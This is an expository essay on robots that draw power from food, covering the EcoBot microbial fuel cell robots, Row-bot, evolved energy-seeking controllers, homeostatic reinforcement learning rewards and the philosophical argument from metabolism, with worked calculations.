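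The group measured the energy in the foods by burning samples in pure oxygen in a bomb calorimeter and recording how much the heat warmed a known mass of water. Half a gram of dried houseflies released about 11,000 joules. A fly weighs around 0.02 grams, but most of that is water. Its dry matter, about 0.004 grams, contains 88 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram bag about nine metres.

The group then ran cells on three foods for 27 days, with three feedings. The table compares the energy in the food with the electricity a cell produced.

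| Food | Energy in the food | Electricity with an air cathode | Electricity with a ferricyanide cathode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table sugar | 1,275 J | 2.8 J | 31.7 J |
| Peach | 124 J | 11.9 J | 43.0 J |
| Flies | 263 J | 40.3 J | 27.8 J |

A cell with an air cathode turned roughly 15 per cent of the energy in flies into electricity, compared with 10 per cent for peach and 0.2 per cent for sugar. Ferricyanide did better with sugar and peach. It gave about twice as much power as air in the first week, but then its output fell while the air cathodes improved. An air cathode is the better choice for a robot that has to keep going, even where it gives less power, because air does not run out.

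### One burst and the wait before the next

EcoBot-II's eight cells were connected in series, so their voltages added up, and they charged six capacitors, as in EcoBot-I. Each burst of energy now had to power the motors, a temperature sensor and a radio transmitter that sent the reading to a desktop computer. The transmitter had a range of about 30 metres indoors.

A capacitor at voltage V stores ½CV² joules, where C is its capacitance, a measure of how much charge it holds per volt. If the circuit switches on at V₁ and off at V₂, each burst releases

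E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²).

The thresholds are fixed, so every burst should use the same amount of energy, and the group's results fit this. The table shows the runs in which the robot had air cathodes. In the first three, the robot travelled 50 centimetres to a lamp, and in the last, it ran until it stopped for good.

| Food and run | Moves | Hours | Electrical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 50 cm | 38 | 15.3 | 2.43 J |
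| Peach, 50 cm | 38 | 7.7 | 2.43 J |
| Flies, 50 cm | 42 | 6.2 | 2.67 J |
| Flies, to exhaustion | 150 | 264 | 9.5 J |

In all four rows, the output divided by the number of moves is about 0.064 joules. Suppose the circuit switched on at 3 volts and off at 2. Then

0.064 = ½C(9 − 4),

which gives a capacitance of about 0.026 farads for the whole bank. At 3 volts the capacitors would hold 0.115 joules, and 0.051 would still be there when the circuit cut off. The next wait would therefore have to replace only the 0.064 joules that the burst had used.

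Eight cells at 20 microwatts each supply 160 microwatts, so the robot had to wait 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes, to store the 0.064 joules it needed for a burst. The burst lasted two or three seconds, during which the robot used energy more than a hundred times as fast as its cells could supply it.

The real waits between moves were longer. On flies, 42 moves in 6.2 hours is one every nine minutes, which means that about 120 microwatts reached the capacitors. But Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *Artificial symbiosis*, describe what seem to be the same runs and say that the robot moved 2 or 3 centimetres every 14 minutes. At that rate it would have made about 26 moves, enough to cover the 50 centimetres at 2 centimetres a move. If the runs are the same, one of the two counts must be wrong. If the smaller count is right and each burst used 0.064 joules, the cells delivered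 about 75 microwatts.

Unlike a tortoise with a flat battery, an EcoBot with drained capacitors could recover by waiting. EcoBot-II's voltage fell to the lower limit after every burst, and the robot started again as soon as the cells had raised it. The condition of the bacteria, however, had to stay within viability limits, and they needed food, water and a tolerable level of acidity. If they died, the robot could not restart, however long it waited.

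Waiting may have increased the energy available. In cells that make sulphide, the sulphide builds up while no current flows, and the longer a cell stays disconnected, the bigger the burst of energy when it reconnects. Ieropoulos and colleagues estimate that changing the timing of the charging circuit to use this effect could improve the robot's performance tenfold, but they did not try it with EcoBot-II.

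### Eleven days on eight flies

In two endurance runs, the group placed the robot six metres from the lamps and let it run until it stopped for good. It lasted 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about 2 metres. It never got close enough to the lamps to detect their heat, so it transmitted room temperature. In the 50-centimetre runs, the readings rose as it approached the lamps.

Melhuish and colleagues recorded 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three-quarters, which fits the 2 metres the robot covered. Their data do not support their statement that it repeated its cycle of moving, sensing and transmitting about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That would be more than 1,200 cycles, and at 2 centimetres each the robot would have travelled about 25 metres. The 14-minute figure comes from the short runs, when the cells had just received fresh food.

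The eight cells together produced an average of only 10 microwatts over the 11 days. The robot turned 1.35 per cent of the energy in its flies into movement, sensing and radio signals, compared with about 15 per cent for a single cell on the bench. Part of the difference is probably that the bench figure covers all the electricity a cell produced, while the robot's figure seems to count only the energy released in bursts, leaving out whatever the control circuit used in between.

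The researchers put one dead fly in each of EcoBot-II's cells at the start and gave the robot no more food after that. Melhuish and colleagues say the robot did not yet catch its food or remove its waste, although Elhuyar, a Basque science magazine, reported that it captured flies by attracting them with the smell of excrement. Ieropoulos and colleagues suggested that a later robot could carry a pheromone-baited trap, which would use no electricity.

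For about the first five days, people also wetted the cathodes each morning with 3 millilitres of artificial seawater, because protons cannot reach a dry electrode. After that, the water that formed at the cathodes kept them damp. The researchers also added 10 millilitres of rainwater a week to the anode compartments to replace the water the cells lost.

How much of the energy came from the flies is also uncertain. Before each run, the group drained the cells through a resistor to use up leftover food, but stopped at a current of 35 microamps to avoid killing the bacteria. With the 2,700-ohm resistor that Melhuish and colleagues describe, that current corresponds to about 3 microwatts per cell, or 26 for all eight, which is more than the robot used on average over the 11 days. The power from leftover food would have kept falling, and the current rose sharply when the flies went in, so the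 flies certainly contributed, but it would take a run with unfed cells to show how much.

EcoBot-II did not yet meet the group's own definition of an autonomous robot. Melhuish and colleagues require such a robot to get its energy from its surroundings and to use more energy in total on its tasks than it had when it set out. EcoBot-II did all its work on the eight flies it started with. Ieropoulos and colleagues call this "some partial form of energetic autonomy", and describe the robot's housing of the bacteria that power it as artificial symbiosis.

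An ordinary battery would have been far better for the job. Researchers at the University of the West of England compare one of their fuel cells, which weighs 100 grams and supplies about 130 joules, with an AA alkaline battery, which weighs 25 grams and holds about 15,000. One AA battery has enough energy for some 1,600 endurance runs. A fuel cell, however, can keep producing electricity as long as its bacteria stay alive, and the researchers note that an earlier stack of sludge cells had run for five years. To benefit from this, a robot needs a steady supply of food and a way to get rid of waste.

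### EcoBot-III, which fetched its own meals

*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes the first robot in the series to both collect its own food and expel what was left after digestion. The robot carried 48 fuel cells in two tiers of 24 and worked in an enclosed arena, where it drove to a dispenser and took in partly processed sewage. It also collected water, which it needed regularly to keep generating power.

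A mechanism above each tier spread the liquid over the cells. A tray underneath caught the overflow and returned it to the vessel that received the food, so food that the bacteria had missed could pass through again (Edwards, 2010). This was the continuous flow that the group had wanted since EcoBot-I, which brought the bacteria fresh food and could carry away their waste.

The robot ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required someone to step in. Without that failure, the bacteria might have kept it going longer. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that the robot fed and watered itself during that time and moved towards light, but that it moved very slowly and used only 1 per cent of the chemical energy in its food.

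EcoBot-III was more self-sufficient than EcoBot-II because nobody had to put food into its cells. But it did not forage as an animal does. People chose and processed the food and put it in the arena, and the robot only had to collect it. In this it was more like Elsie with her hutch, but unlike Elsie, it actually ran independently for a week.

The machinery for eating and excreting also uses energy. In their work on EcoBot-I, Ieropoulos and his colleagues had warned that a continuous-flow robot would need power for small pumps, filters, and sensors for temperature, acidity and liquid level. Each part can also break, as one did after seven days.

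Popular Science contrasts EcoBot-III with the Energetically Autonomous Tactile Robot, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA that was meant to burn plant matter for fuel. Burning releases more of the food's energy, but microbes can use a wider range of organic matter, including wet matter such as sewage.

After EcoBot-III, the group looked for better fuels and better ways to connect cells. *Waste powers autonomous robots*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, reports that the group had tried rotten fruit, grass clippings, prawn shells and dead flies and was turning to urine. One plan was a portable urinal for festivals that would generate electricity. A urinal doesn't have to move or find fuel, so it suits a weak, steady power source better than a robot does. The group also worked with researchers elsewhere on a simplified fuel cell model for simulated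 robots, which Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues used in *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*.

Other engineers adopted the same way of storing energy. *Low Power Microrobotics*, a study in NASA's archive, considered what a space explorer weighing about a kilogram would need if it ran on a microbial fuel cell. In the final test, a fuel cell charged a large capacitor, which then discharged to activate a locomotion system. The test did not include finding food.

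### Row-bot, which floated on its food

A floating robot may not have to search for food if the water contains enough of it. Hemma Philamore, a doctoral student in Bristol, built Row-bot on this principle with Jonathan Rossiter, Andrew Stinchcombe and Ieropoulos, and they described it in *Row-bot* (2015). The robot imitates the water boatman, an insect that rows through the water and feeds there.

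Row-bot's stomach was a single fuel cell with an opening at each end. According to the trade site GlobalSpec, a flexible plastic envelope bent to open both ends, and the broad mouth swept in water and any particles floating in it. The mouth then closed while the bacteria fed on what was in the water. One cell's voltage is too low to run a motor, so EcoBot-II connected eight. Row-bot instead used an off-the-shelf circuit that raises the voltage while lowering the current, which saved the weight of seven more cells.

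To keep going, a robot like this has to get more energy from each mouthful than it uses to reach the next one:

energy from one stomachful > rowing + opening and closing the mouth + running the circuits.

Philamore and her colleagues report that the cell generated more energy than the robot required, which they call the first demonstration of energy autonomy in a swimming robot powered by a microbial fuel cell. If this holds for a complete robot, it is a stronger result than EcoBot-II's, because an energy surplus on every cycle would keep the robot operating as long as the water contained food and nothing broke.

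The group had not yet put the robot together, so the surplus came from comparing the energy one part produced with the energy another used. element14, an online community for electronics engineers, quotes the team as saying that the next stage was to integrate the parts and add switching circuits that would also run on the fuel cell. Those circuits would use some of the surplus, and any energy lost in joining the parts would reduce it further. Evan Ackerman adds in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the body still had too much drag and that the paddles needed better materials and a stroke closer to the insect's.

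Row-bot took its food from the liquid around it, so nobody would have had to feed it. But it did not search for richer water, and the University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* says that it can be totally independent only if the fluid contains enough energy. In clean water, it would not gain more energy than it used, however well it rowed. The group kept working on the mouth and stomach, and *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) presents a soft version of both for robots that feed on organic matter in the water around them.

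## What energy dependence changed in behaviour

The robots and simulated agents described so far drove to chargers, chose between food and mates, or crept toward a lamp powered by energy from a few flies. Their light sensors, scoring formulas or designers' wiring might explain much of this behaviour, and the need for energy might add little. To find out what that need added, an experimenter has to remove or reduce it and see what changes.

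There are several ways to do this, and they answer different questions.

| Comparison | What a difference in behaviour would show |
|---|---|
| The same robot with a limited supply and with unlimited power | Having to find energy matters |
| The same robot on a working charge and on an energy counter | A physical supply adds something that a number does not |
| A controller that senses its energy level and one that cannot | The robot uses information about its own state |

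### Which comparisons the experiments made

Floreano and Mondada's Khepera earned no points for recharging, so if its battery counter had never fallen, evolution would not have favoured networks that drove to the charging patch. The energy limit must therefore have caused the return trips. It is harder to say whether the robot needed to sense its battery, because one that crossed the patch every 12 seconds regardless of its charge would also have survived. The tests that Floreano and Mondada review changed the robot's surroundings but left the counter running.

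Kanagawa and Doya came closest to removing the energy limit from evolution itself. In their control, only random mutation changed the agents' reward weights. Food became rewarding to almost every agent only when energy governed births and deaths. Elfwing and Doya varied the number of energy sources, but all their populations lived under an energy limit.

Stovold and colleagues' robot, which had to charge inside a hot zone, decided what it needed by simulating a flock of virtual agents. The flock drifted between two points, one for charge and one for temperature, and the pull of each point changed with the robot's own readings. As a control, the researchers replaced the flock with fixed thresholds on the readings. Both versions could sense the charge, so the comparison doesn't show how a robot without that sense would behave, only how the two ways of deciding differ.

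Nobody seems to have run one controller first on a counter and then on a real battery.

### Holding the energy reading still

*Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents* describes a more direct test, which Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke ran at the University of Skövde in Sweden. They simulated a Khepera robot in a square arena with two identical lamps. An invisible charging area lay under one lamp, chosen at random for each trial. A neural network with no hidden units set the wheel speeds from the robot's distance sensors, light sensors and energy counter. The counter fell at a steady rate and jumped to full when the robot entered the charging area. Evolution favoured the networks that kept the counter above zero longest.

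Once they had a good network, the researchers clamped the counter, holding it at one value for a whole trial whatever the robot did. They ran ten trials at each of 50 values from empty to full. At values from 0 to 0.4, the robot mostly drove in wide loops from one lamp to the other. From 0.7 to 1 it mostly circled a single lamp, and in the middle range it mixed the two. The same value could produce different behaviour, depending on where the robot started and on random noise. At 0.7, the robot settled into one kind of tight circling in 70 per cent of trials, another kind in 20 per cent, and a mixed pattern in 10 per cent.

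This behaviour makes sense when the lamps look the same and the robot cannot see which one has the charger. The network has no memory, so the same sensor readings always produce the same wheel speeds. But a full counter means the robot has just been on the charging area, so the lamp beside it is the right one and it should stay. A low counter means it has not charged for a while and should try the other lamp. Montebelli and his co-authors credit this to the counter's slow pace. The counter changed about ten times more slowly than the robot's sensing and steering, so it gave the network information about the recent past that the network could not store itself.

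Clamping the counter makes two of the comparisons in the table possible, at least for a finished controller. With the counter clamped at full, a robot has unlimited power and keeps circling one lamp even if the charger is under the other. Clamped at any value, the counter gives the robot no information about where the charger is. The test does not show what would have evolved without an energy limit, and that question has no useful answer here because every network would have received a perfect score.

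In a second experiment, robots managed with little use of the reading. The lamps now alternated between shining steadily and flickering, going dark at every third time step. While they flickered, the area under the chosen lamp drained energy instead of supplying it. The researchers evolved the old kind of network on this task, and the resulting robots drove in the same wide loops throughout, passing close enough to the lamps to charge when the light was steady and swinging slightly wider when it flickered. They relied on geometry and the light sensors and ignored the charging area's effect on their counters.

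The researchers also tried a design that left the old network unchanged and added small networks trained to predict the next sensor readings. When the network that best predicted flickering light took over, the program replaced the real energy reading with one that fell at a different rate. Evolution had to set only that rate, and even a random search quickly found values that worked. With a suitable rate, the robot left the lamp when the light flickered and returned when it was steady. Montebelli and his co-authors compare this to an animal whose body reacts to an expected harm as if it had already begun. They accept that the design can reasonably be criticised as tailored to this robot, since they chose what to override after seeing how the first robot worked.

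A false reading steered the robot as well as a true one would have, so the robot's behaviour depended on the reading and not on actual energy. The researchers also play down the role of energy. When they consider whether a neural mechanism could replace the counter, they answer that the combination of fast and slow processes is what matters. On that account, any slow variable would work as long as it rose when the robot reached the charger.

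### Evolved robots on a simulated fuel cell

The counter in those experiments drained steadily and refilled instantly, unlike a microbial fuel cell. In 2010 the Skövde researchers and the Bristol group that built the EcoBots published two simulations in which a model fuel cell powered the robot.

In one simulation study, Montebelli and colleagues used a realistic model that needed very little computing. To stay viable, the robot had to maintain both the water at the cathode and the chemical energy left in the food at the anode. After a genetic algorithm had adapted the simulated robots, their behaviour shifted from moment to moment with the water and food levels, without a separate program for choosing between actions. The researchers compared two strategies that kept a robot going, continuous movement and movement in pulses. EcoBot-II could move only in pulses because its cells were too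 weak for continuous movement.

In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (2010), Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues gave a robot in a three-dimensional simulator a standard problem in which it had to maintain two resources. Its controller, a type of GasNet, combined what the robot saw with the state of its fuel cell. A GasNet is a neural network whose units can also release a simulated gas that changes how other units respond. Two workable strategies evolved, and in both the robot's activity followed a regular cycle that the researchers describe as motivation-like. According to the review *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, the robots also evolved to anticipate by turning and tilting their cameras.

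Lowe and his co-authors then changed the fuel cell's properties without letting the robots evolve further. The robots did worse, and in particular lost some of their ability to anticipate, even when the change made the energy supply much less demanding. The researchers take this as support for the view that a robot's own motivations need to be grounded in energy, and that this grounding is critical to adaptivity and cognition.

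The result fits that view, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Evolution tunes a controller to the conditions it meets, so almost any later change does harm. When Floreano and Mondada moved the Khepera's light, the robot ran out of energy in the wrong corner, but that doesn't show that the light's position is critical to cognition. To show that a demanding supply produces anticipation, the researchers would need to evolve a second population on the easier fuel cell from the start and find that it never learned to anticipate.

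A fuel cell might change a robot's behaviour because it takes time to turn a meal into current. Suppose a robot can store 10 units of energy, uses 1 unit a second, and gets no current from a meal until 6 seconds after eating it. It must eat while it still has at least 6 units. A robot whose energy counter jumps to full on contact with its energy source can wait until the last moment, as the Khepera did. A slow supply therefore favours a robot that acts on what it will need a little later, although a counter with a built-in delay would favour the same thing.

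Montebelli's doctoral thesis, *Modeling the Role of Energy Management in Embodied Cognition*, claims more broadly that the fuel cell's changing state is a "powerful motivational engine" that biases the robot toward behaviours suited to its situation and helps it readapt quickly to new tasks. It also says that adaptation tends to turn the limits of the energy supply into opportunities, which produce a rich variety of workable behaviours. The plain counter had already produced the bias and the quick readaptation in the two-lamp arena, so neither requires a fuel cell. The variety is more likely to depend on the fuel cell, because moving in pulses makes sense mainly when power arrives slowly.

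The Skövde group also planned to transfer these ideas to a humanoid robot. In a poster, Kiryazov, Lowe and colleagues, in *From the virtual to the robotic*, proposed a robot with a relaxed way of moving and an energetic one, and a quantity called arousal to choose between them:

arousal = energy × (work cue × work deficit + fuel cue × fuel deficit).

The part in brackets is cue times deficit, summed over both needs. This sum is multiplied by the available energy, so a pressing need does not make a depleted robot move quickly. For example, if the fuel cue is 0.5, the fuel deficit is 0.9 and there is no work to do, arousal is 0.36 when energy is 0.8 but 0.045 when energy is 0.1. The robot would approach the same fuel slowly when its energy is low. The poster gives the plan for the experiment but no results.

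### Making the reward depend on need

In those simulations, evolution shaped how a robot's energy level affected its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the designer can instead make the reward depend on the energy level. The Cyber Rodents, however, received a reward of 1 for a capture whether their batteries were nearly empty or full.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed the best-known alternative, in work published in 2011 and 2014. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews it, along with its links to control theory. They use the word drive for a measure of how far an animal's internal state is from its target. For a robot with charge H and a target of 1, a simple drive is the squared deficit:

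D = (1 − H)².

The homeostatic reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

The table shows what a battery pack that adds 0.2 to the charge is worth under this rule and under a fixed reward.

| Charge before | Drive before | Drive after | Homeostatic reward | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 |
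| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

The pack is worth seven times as much to the robot at 0.2 as at 0.8, and the fixed reward ignores the difference. If a full battery could overfill, another pack would take it past the target and earn −0.04. In general, a pack that adds k to a robot with deficit d earns

r = 2dk − k².

When the pack is small, the first term dominates, so the reward is roughly proportional to the deficit times the size of the meal. The cue-times-deficit formula is based on the same product.

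A robot that learns from this reward does not need a separate switch between feeding and mating. Suppose a mating is worth 0.1, and a pack and a partner are equally close. The robot should go for the pack if 0.4d − 0.04 is more than 0.1, which means a deficit above 0.35 (a charge below 0.65). The program must receive the charge as an input. Otherwise the same pack at the same distance would give different rewards at different times, and the program could only learn their average.

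A drive can also be the sum of squared deficits in several quantities, such as charge and temperature. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that few studies have given artificial agents any need other than energy. Stovold's robot, which could overheat, is one of the few.

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to an agent that controlled its movements directly, instead of choosing from ready-made actions such as "approach food". They call it a neural homeostat. Its only rewards came from its bodily state, and it learned to keep that state stable. They compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, and the one based on the difference in drive did best.

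A little algebra shows one advantage of using the difference. Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives at later steps. The discounted sum of all future rewards is then

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can no longer change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive low from now on. A designer could instead subtract the drive from the agent's reward at every step. This favours the same behaviour while the agent lives, but different behaviour when it can die.

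Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a charge of 0.3 can either keep its charge there by foraging constantly or give up. If it gives up, its charge falls by 0.1 a step, and the trial ends at zero. When the program subtracts the drive from the reward at every step, foraging brings a penalty of 0.49 each time, which adds up to 4.9 after discounting. Giving up brings penalties of 0.64, 0.81 and 1, or 2.18 after discounting, so the agent learns to let its charge run out. If the reward is the drop in drive from one step to the next, foraging totals 0 and giving up totals about −0.46, so the agent learns to keep foraging. A designer could instead add a large penalty for running out of charge, but would then have to choose its size.

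### Bodies that get worse at looking after themselves

In the simplest homeostatic agents, a low charge changes what the agent is rewarded for but not what it can do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tries to connect reward and ability by simulating agents with "vulnerable" bodies, which become harder for the agents to regulate as their condition worsens. Each agent senses its surroundings and its own internal state, and in one version of the experiment it also senses its partner's internal state.

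*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes several ways to program such a body. As a stored energy value falls, the program can make the sensors less precise, lower the maximum force the agent can exert, make each action use more energy, or allow less computing at each step. The paper also proposes making some states irreversible, so that an agent that enters one permanently loses some of its capacity to act or learn.

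Suppose a robot loses 0.005 of its charge every second and drives at one metre a second. A pack 10 metres away costs it 0.05 of its charge, so it can wait until it has only 5 per cent left. Now let its speed in metres a second equal its charge, so that it slows down as it weakens. Starting from a charge H, it can cover 100H² metres before it stops. To reach the pack it needs

100H² ≥ 10,

or a charge of about 0.32. A vulnerable robot has to set out with more than six times as much energy in hand, and if it waits until its charge is 0.2, it will stop after 4 metres.

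*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a further role for interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state. Estimates of that state are the system's main source of reward and also control how it learns, for example when it explores and when it uses what it knows. The paper contrasts this with existing methods that account for uncertainty when estimating values but do not treat it as something to regulate. Like the 2025 list of ways to weaken a body, the framework is a proposal, so it adds no evidence about how much these features would change a robot's behaviour.

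### What a counter leaves out

The most interesting results in this field required only a counter that tracked energy. With such a counter, the Khepera returned home late, the Cyber Rodents traded off feeding against mating, and the two-lamp robot changed from circling to searching. In each case the controller received energy only as a number, so the same number from a real battery gauge would have had the same effect.

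A real battery also affects the robot without going through the controller, because its voltage drops as it drains. The Jasmine swarm robots ran on lithium batteries that fell from 4.2 volts when full to 3.05 volts when the robot stopped. A motor wired straight to such a battery would turn about a quarter more slowly at the end, so a 20-second trip to the charger could take up to 27 seconds. The Khepera reached its charger with less than a second to spare, so with a battery whose voltage dropped it would have stopped on the way. If it had evolved on a real battery, it would presumably have left a few seconds earlier.

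Fuel cells have larger effects. Tsompanas, You and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks Predicting Microbial Fuel Cells Output for Soft Robotics Applications*, note that the behaviour of these cells is less well defined than that of lithium batteries. They trained a neural network to predict a cell's output from its earlier output and the amounts fed to it, so that a robot's controller could work out when and how much to feed it. The largest recorded change in behaviour from a physical supply is EcoBot-II's long wait between bursts of movement, but a circuit with two fixed voltages produced that wait. The robot steered toward the lamp the same way in every burst.

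Running out of real power also has consequences that running down a counter does not. When a Cyber Rodent's counter reached zero, the robot kept driving under the control of its next virtual individual, whereas a Jasmine robot with a flat battery stopped where it was and got in the way of the others.

The experiments recorded few such physical effects, and most concerned how fast a robot moved or whether it moved at all. The simulations suggest that programmers can reproduce the slowness and sagging once they know about them. But the evidence is limited, because few researchers who used real batteries recorded both charge and behaviour.

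Walter's tortoise is the only design in which a physical energy supply would have changed what the robot sought. A weak battery was supposed to send it to a lamp that it otherwise avoided. To get the same effect in a simulation that tracks energy with a counter, a programmer would first have to know how the valves respond to a weak battery and write that response into the simulation.

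## Whether a robot that feeds has a metabolism

A charged battery lets a robot move, but it doesn't repair a worn wheel or add anything to the robot's body. An animal's food supplies energy and also becomes muscle, skin and blood, replacing material that is always breaking down. Human red blood cells, for example, last about four months, so the body has to keep making new ones. Metabolism includes this rebuilding as well as the energy supply, and some philosophers argue that nothing without a metabolism can have self-concern, however well it forages. If they are right, Elsie and the Cyber Rodents could not have had self-concern, and the only foraging robots for which the question remains open are the EcoBots, which carried living bacteria.

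### The argument from metabolism

The argument goes back to the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) and his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). One chapter criticises cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, to which Walter and Ashby both contributed. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposeful behaviour as behaviour that feedback from a goal keeps correcting. By this standard, a torpedo that homes on the sound of a ship has a purpose, as a hunting cat does. Jonas replied that the torpedo only serves a purpose, which belongs to the people who launched it. He thought organisms have purposes of their own because they have needs, and have needs because they have a metabolism.

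His argument, applied to robots, runs as follows:

1. An organism exists only by constantly remaking itself out of matter that it takes in.
2. Its existence is therefore at stake in what it does, since it will cease to exist if it fails to find that matter.
3. Some things are therefore good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anybody else thinks of them, and so they matter to it.
4. A machine that only burns fuel does not remake itself, and when it stops it is still the same machine.
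5. Its existence is therefore not at stake in what it does, and nothing matters to it.

Jonas compared an organism with an engine. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves as exhaust while the engine's parts stay the same, but the matter that passes through an organism makes up the organism for a while. Later writers call this condition precariousness, meaning that the parts of the system decay unless its own activity keeps renewing them.

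Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on artificial life and the philosophy of cognition, brought the argument into robotics in 2003. He argued that a robot does not gain purposes of its own when its sensors and motors form a closed loop with its surroundings, although many roboticists had hoped that such a loop would give the robot's behaviour meaning for the robot. Jonas's reasoning also applies to a robot with a battery, even though the battery seems to give it something to lose. When the battery runs down, the robot can no longer move, but its wheels, wires and processor are all still there, so only somebody who wants the robot to move has a reason to call this a loss.

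Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* that in the simplest organisms, sensing and moving are part of metabolism and work by the same kinds of chemical change as the processes inside the cell. Some larger organisms that depend on movement developed a specialised system for sensing and acting. Its moment-to-moment activity is separate from metabolism, but metabolism still has to build and maintain it. A robot with a battery has something like this specialised system, but the battery only powers it, and nothing in the robot builds it.

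One objection is that a system's existence can be at stake without anything mattering to it. A candle flame exists only as long as it keeps melting wax, drawing it up the wick and pulling in air, yet few people would say that the wax matters to the flame. In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo accepted that self-production is not enough, because a system that only produces itself either exists or does not, and nothing can be better or worse for it while it exists. He added a condition called adaptivity, which requires the system to detect when it is drifting toward the limits of its viability and act to turn back. A flame does neither and burns until the wax is gone. Barandiaran and Moreno make a similar addition in *Adaptivity*. They think that a basic metabolism may explain where purposes and norms come from, but that adaptivity also requires a subsystem that regulates the rest.

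Some foraging robots meet the added condition, at least roughly. The Khepera, for example, turned for home as its counter approached zero. The argument that these robots have no metabolism therefore depends on their lack of self-production.

Even with both conditions, the argument may establish less than Jonas wanted. Water is good for a tree, and a tree regulates its water by closing the pores in its leaves, but this doesn't show that the tree minds a drought. Jonas held that even the simplest organisms have some form of concern. Someone who doubts this can agree that trees, unlike robots, have needs of their own, and still deny that having a need is the same as minding whether it is met.

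### Flat batteries, starved animals and spores

The claim that a machine survives its own stopping is easy to test on particular cases.

| Case | Can it start again? | Does it build and repair its own body? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a flat battery | Yes, with a charge or a new battery | No |
| Animal that has starved to death | No | Yes, until it died |
| Dormant bacterial spore | Yes, when food and water return | Not while dormant |

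A robot left uncharged in a cupboard for a year is still the same robot when it is recharged, though its lithium battery may need replacing. A starving animal, by contrast, breaks down its own muscle for fuel, and eventually its cells cannot maintain their membranes. Feeding the body after that does not help, because it can no longer use the food.

A simple calculation shows why the two differ. A battery's charge is only the energy it has gained less what it has used, so a charger works as well on an empty battery as on a half-full one. In a cell, the molecules that turn food into new cell material are themselves among the things the cell makes. Let n be the number of such molecules, g the rate at which each one produces another when there is food, and d the rate at which they break down. Then

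change in n per minute = gn − dn.

Suppose a cell has 1,000 of these molecules and d is 0.1. After 30 minutes without food, it has about 50 left. If food returns and g is 0.2, the number grows back to 1,000 in another 30 minutes. After 100 minutes without food, the expected number is 0.05, so probably none are left. Once n is zero, gn is zero however much food there is, so the cell never recovers.

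Spores are a harder case for Jonas's claim that organisms must always be active. Some bacteria turn into spores when food runs short, and biologists have revived spores after decades. A dormant spore has almost no detectable metabolism, yet it is still an organism. A defender could say that the spore is alive because it can resume its metabolism, but a robot with a flat battery can also resume what it was doing, so the ability to survive a stop does not separate organisms from machines. The spore differs from the robot in that a bacterium's own metabolism made it, and it will rebuild itself when it germinates. We should therefore base the argument on self-production and drop the claim about constant activity.

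A simulated robot can die permanently without having a metabolism. Once the program deleted a virtual Cyber Rodent, nothing could bring it back unless somebody had kept a copy. But its 51 genes did not decay while it lived, and nothing it did renewed them.

### A cell steered by its own chemistry

Most of the foraging robots measured their energy with a gauge or a counter. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated a cell with neither. Chemotaxis is movement toward or away from chemicals, and many bacteria do this with only two movements. They run, swimming straight ahead, and they tumble, which leaves them facing in a random direction.

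The simulated cell takes in a material M and an energy source E and turns them into a catalyst C and waste W:

M + E → C + W.

The reaction that makes C also requires C, and C steadily breaks down. The chance that the cell tumbles at any step is proportional to the amount of C inside it. A well-fed cell makes plenty of C, so it tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is. Where food is scarce, C runs low and the cell swims away. The cell cannot detect the direction of food, but it tends to stop where there is enough to keep it alive.

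Egbert and his co-authors spread 100 of these cells over a square arena with the food concentrated in one place, and the cells gathered there. In further experiments they changed what the arena contained:

- With a second kind of food everywhere, the cells stayed put and hardly moved toward the richer spot, much as a charged Elsie was meant to stay out of her hutch.
- With two foods in separate corners, the cells collected in both. A chemical that blocked the use of one food made them leave that corner and stay in the other.
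- A poison drove the cells away, although they had nothing that could detect it. It reduced their C, so they ran.
- One food was useless without a substance found only along the opposite side of the arena. Cells that had passed through that strip later gathered at the food, and the others did not.

A robot's battery gauge would not register a substance that corroded the motors, and it would register a wrong kind of fuel only once the charge began to fall. A gauge can also be wrong. When Montebelli's group held a robot's energy reading at full, the robot circled one lamp as if it had just charged. Nobody can falsify the simulated cell's reading in that way without altering its metabolism, because the substance that determines the cell's tumbling also keeps the reaction going. Among the robots, Elsie comes closest, since a weak battery was supposed to directly change how the robot's valves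 responded, though the battery did not make the valves.

Egbert and colleagues wrote the model's rule linking C to tumbling themselves, and chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the behaviour they were interested in. The cells never use up the food, and a starving cell keeps running. Egbert and colleagues also report that a simpler reaction, in which C does not help to make itself, would have produced much of the same behaviour. Self-production, the feature on which the philosophical argument depends, therefore had little effect on how the cells moved.

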